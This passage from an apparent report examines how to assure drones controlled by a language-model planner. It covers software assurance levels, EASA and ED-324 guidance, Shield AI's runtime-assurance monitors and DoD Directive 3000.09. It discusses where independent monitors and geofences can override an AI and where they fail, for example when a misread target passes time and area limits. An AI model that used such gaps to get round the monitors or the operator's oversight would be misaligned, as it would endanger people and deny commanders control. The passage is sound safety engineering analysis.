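| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of an airliner | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
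| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing under this standard |

Engineers must also trace each requirement through the design to the code and its tests, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do more of the checking. A level describes the rigor of this work, not a measured failure rate. Level A software can still contain mistakes, particularly if its requirements were wrong.

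Nobody could produce this evidence for a language model, because no line of code corresponds to understanding an order. The surveillance drone's monitor and backup controller are ordinary programs, so engineers could develop them to whichever level the safety assessment requires. This is easier if the monitor is small, because testing every condition in a distance check is manageable and would take far less work than testing a monitor that forecasts weather, traffic and mission progress.

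A "certified autopilot" is one for which a regulator has accepted this kind of evidence. The approval applies to particular software and hardware, installed and used in specified ways. It does not cover the commands that other components send to the autopilot. If the planner orders a flight to the wrong sector, an autopilot with Level A software will fly there accurately.

Many small drones never go through this process. Ramos Silva and Burke explain that regulators normally approve a small drone for a particular operation, based on a risk assessment, instead of certifying the aircraft type. In Europe the accepted method is called SORA, and its result determines what evidence the operator needs about the drone's design and use. For the surveillance drone, such an assessment would cover the people on the ground beneath the flight and other aircraft nearby, but not normally whether the drone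 was watching the sector the commander meant.

### What aviation authorities propose for language models

Ramos Silva and Burke found no published aviation standard for assuring AI as of November 2026, and regulators' guidance was not binding. In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, a draft of its broadest guidance so far, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends earlier guidance to more kinds of AI and to "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

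It is also the only guidance from regulators on language models that Ramos Silva and Burke identify. By their account, the draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user has no control over how its provider designed it. It allows such a model only up to Level D, and only where the model cannot contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. They conclude that all safety claims for an operational version of their system would have to rest on a monitor and a means of stopping the drone, each with its own assurance, and none could rest on the language model.

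For the surveillance drone's fence, this matches the design in which the verified switch works whatever the planner commands. Choosing the target is harder. If following the wrong truck could lead to an attack on it, the planner's error contributes to something far worse than a slight degradation, and no monitor prevents that. EASA's guidance covers civil aviation, so it would not settle the matter for a military drone, but the same reasoning would require someone to check the target independently.

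EASA's conference paper applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organizations use. A tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs assurance in proportion to the risk. An operator who presses "approve" based on the planner's own description of the target has not independently verified the planner's output.

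For its highest level of automation, the draft also describes an oversight system that is independent of the AI in function and technology. This system monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke note that their server constrains the model but does not alert anyone. Alerts would be fairly easy to add, and the test of repeated refusals would show whether they worked.

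EASA is separately turning parts of its guidance into rules and published a first proposal in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow later.

Industry is writing its own standard, developed jointly by EUROCAE in Europe, which calls it ED-324, and SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service, and only up to Level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. A later issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

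This first issue almost certainly does not cover a commercial language model, because the model's training usually includes reinforcement learning and a drone builder cannot inspect the process. Engineers might still be able to follow ED-324 for other parts of the drone, such as a neural network that detects obstacles for the monitor, provided a failure of that network would be classified as no worse than major.

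The standard, ED-324, is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A builder who needs approval before then can use existing software standards for the monitor and backup controller, which contain no learned parts, and F3269-21 for how they fit together.

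### Monitors for military aircraft

Shield AI, an American defense company, is building a monitor for Hivemind, its software for flying uncrewed aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), an account on the company's website, describes a system with several monitors between Hivemind and the flight controls. The company designed the system to comply with F3269-21 and tested it in stages during 2025.

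In June, a Cessna 170 carried the ground-collision monitor, which gave "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. This tested detection but not the monitor's ability to take control. In August, the team put the monitor on a small remote-control aircraft with Hivemind in command. Hivemind planned routes into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. This was the same kind of test as the one at Eglin, with simulated terrain in place of an airspace boundary.

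A flight in November tested two monitors together, one for terrain and one for keeping a safe distance from other aircraft. With traffic on the right and terrain to avoid, the aircraft turned left and climbed. Combined tests are important because two recovery maneuvers that are each safe on their own can conflict. For example, a monitor that checked only for traffic might turn the aircraft into a hillside.

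Logan, who works for Shield AI, does not report how many runs the team flew or how many failed. He also leaves out the thresholds and the rules for choosing between monitors, which an outside evaluator would need. He calls the design "certifiable", which means that the company hopes to have it approved, not that a regulator has approved it. Shield AI planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026. The system's stated purpose is to keep the autonomy's commands from endangering the flight, so even a complete success would provide no evidence about the choice of target.

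Less is public about SAMURAI, a joint US–Japanese project on runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft. A short summary from the Royal Australian Air Force describes drones that monitor their own performance and fly with next-generation fighters. It does not explain how the monitor is designed, including whether it has its own sensors, what it measures or what happens when it intervenes. "Monitor their own performance" could mean that an independent program on the same aircraft does the monitoring, or that the AI evaluates its own performance, which would not be runtime assurance as F3269-21 defines it.

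These military accounts, including the one from Eglin, are evidence that a monitor can override other kinds of autonomy in flight, but none describes a language model in command. Since the monitor does not depend on how the planner works, much of that evidence should also apply to a language model when the task is enforcing the fence or avoiding terrain. It does not apply to misunderstood orders, because a program that follows preset waypoints cannot make that mistake.

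### Directive 3000.09 and the operator's intent

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Anyone seeking approval should check for later changes. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing to show, among other things, that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

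An envelope can provide good evidence that a drone will stay within its limits on time and area. If the commander intends an armed drone to operate only in sector A and only before noon, engineers can encode those limits as a geofence and a deadline. They can prove that the backup controller takes the drone out of the sector in time, then test it by ordering the drone to stay. The design also suits the requirement to stop or ask for more input, because a recovery function can hold the drone in a safe place while the operator decides.

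That evidence covers only the part of the commander's intention that someone has written down as limits. In the two-truck case, both trucks could be inside the permitted area before the deadline, and a strike on either would meet the area and time limits.

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Suppose the planner mislabels truck 15 as "truck from depot", and an operator approves an attack on it because of that label. The weapon would probably still count as semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target.

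The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as the surveillance drone, although the drone's pictures may help someone choose a target for another weapon. Its designers could still keep the evidence that a reviewer would need after an attack that used those pictures: the commander's original message, the video of the truck leaving the depot, the candidates that the operator saw, and the operator's answer. The drone should record these where the planner cannot alter them. The reviewer should also have the results of the tests with planted wrong targets, which show how often operators catch them.
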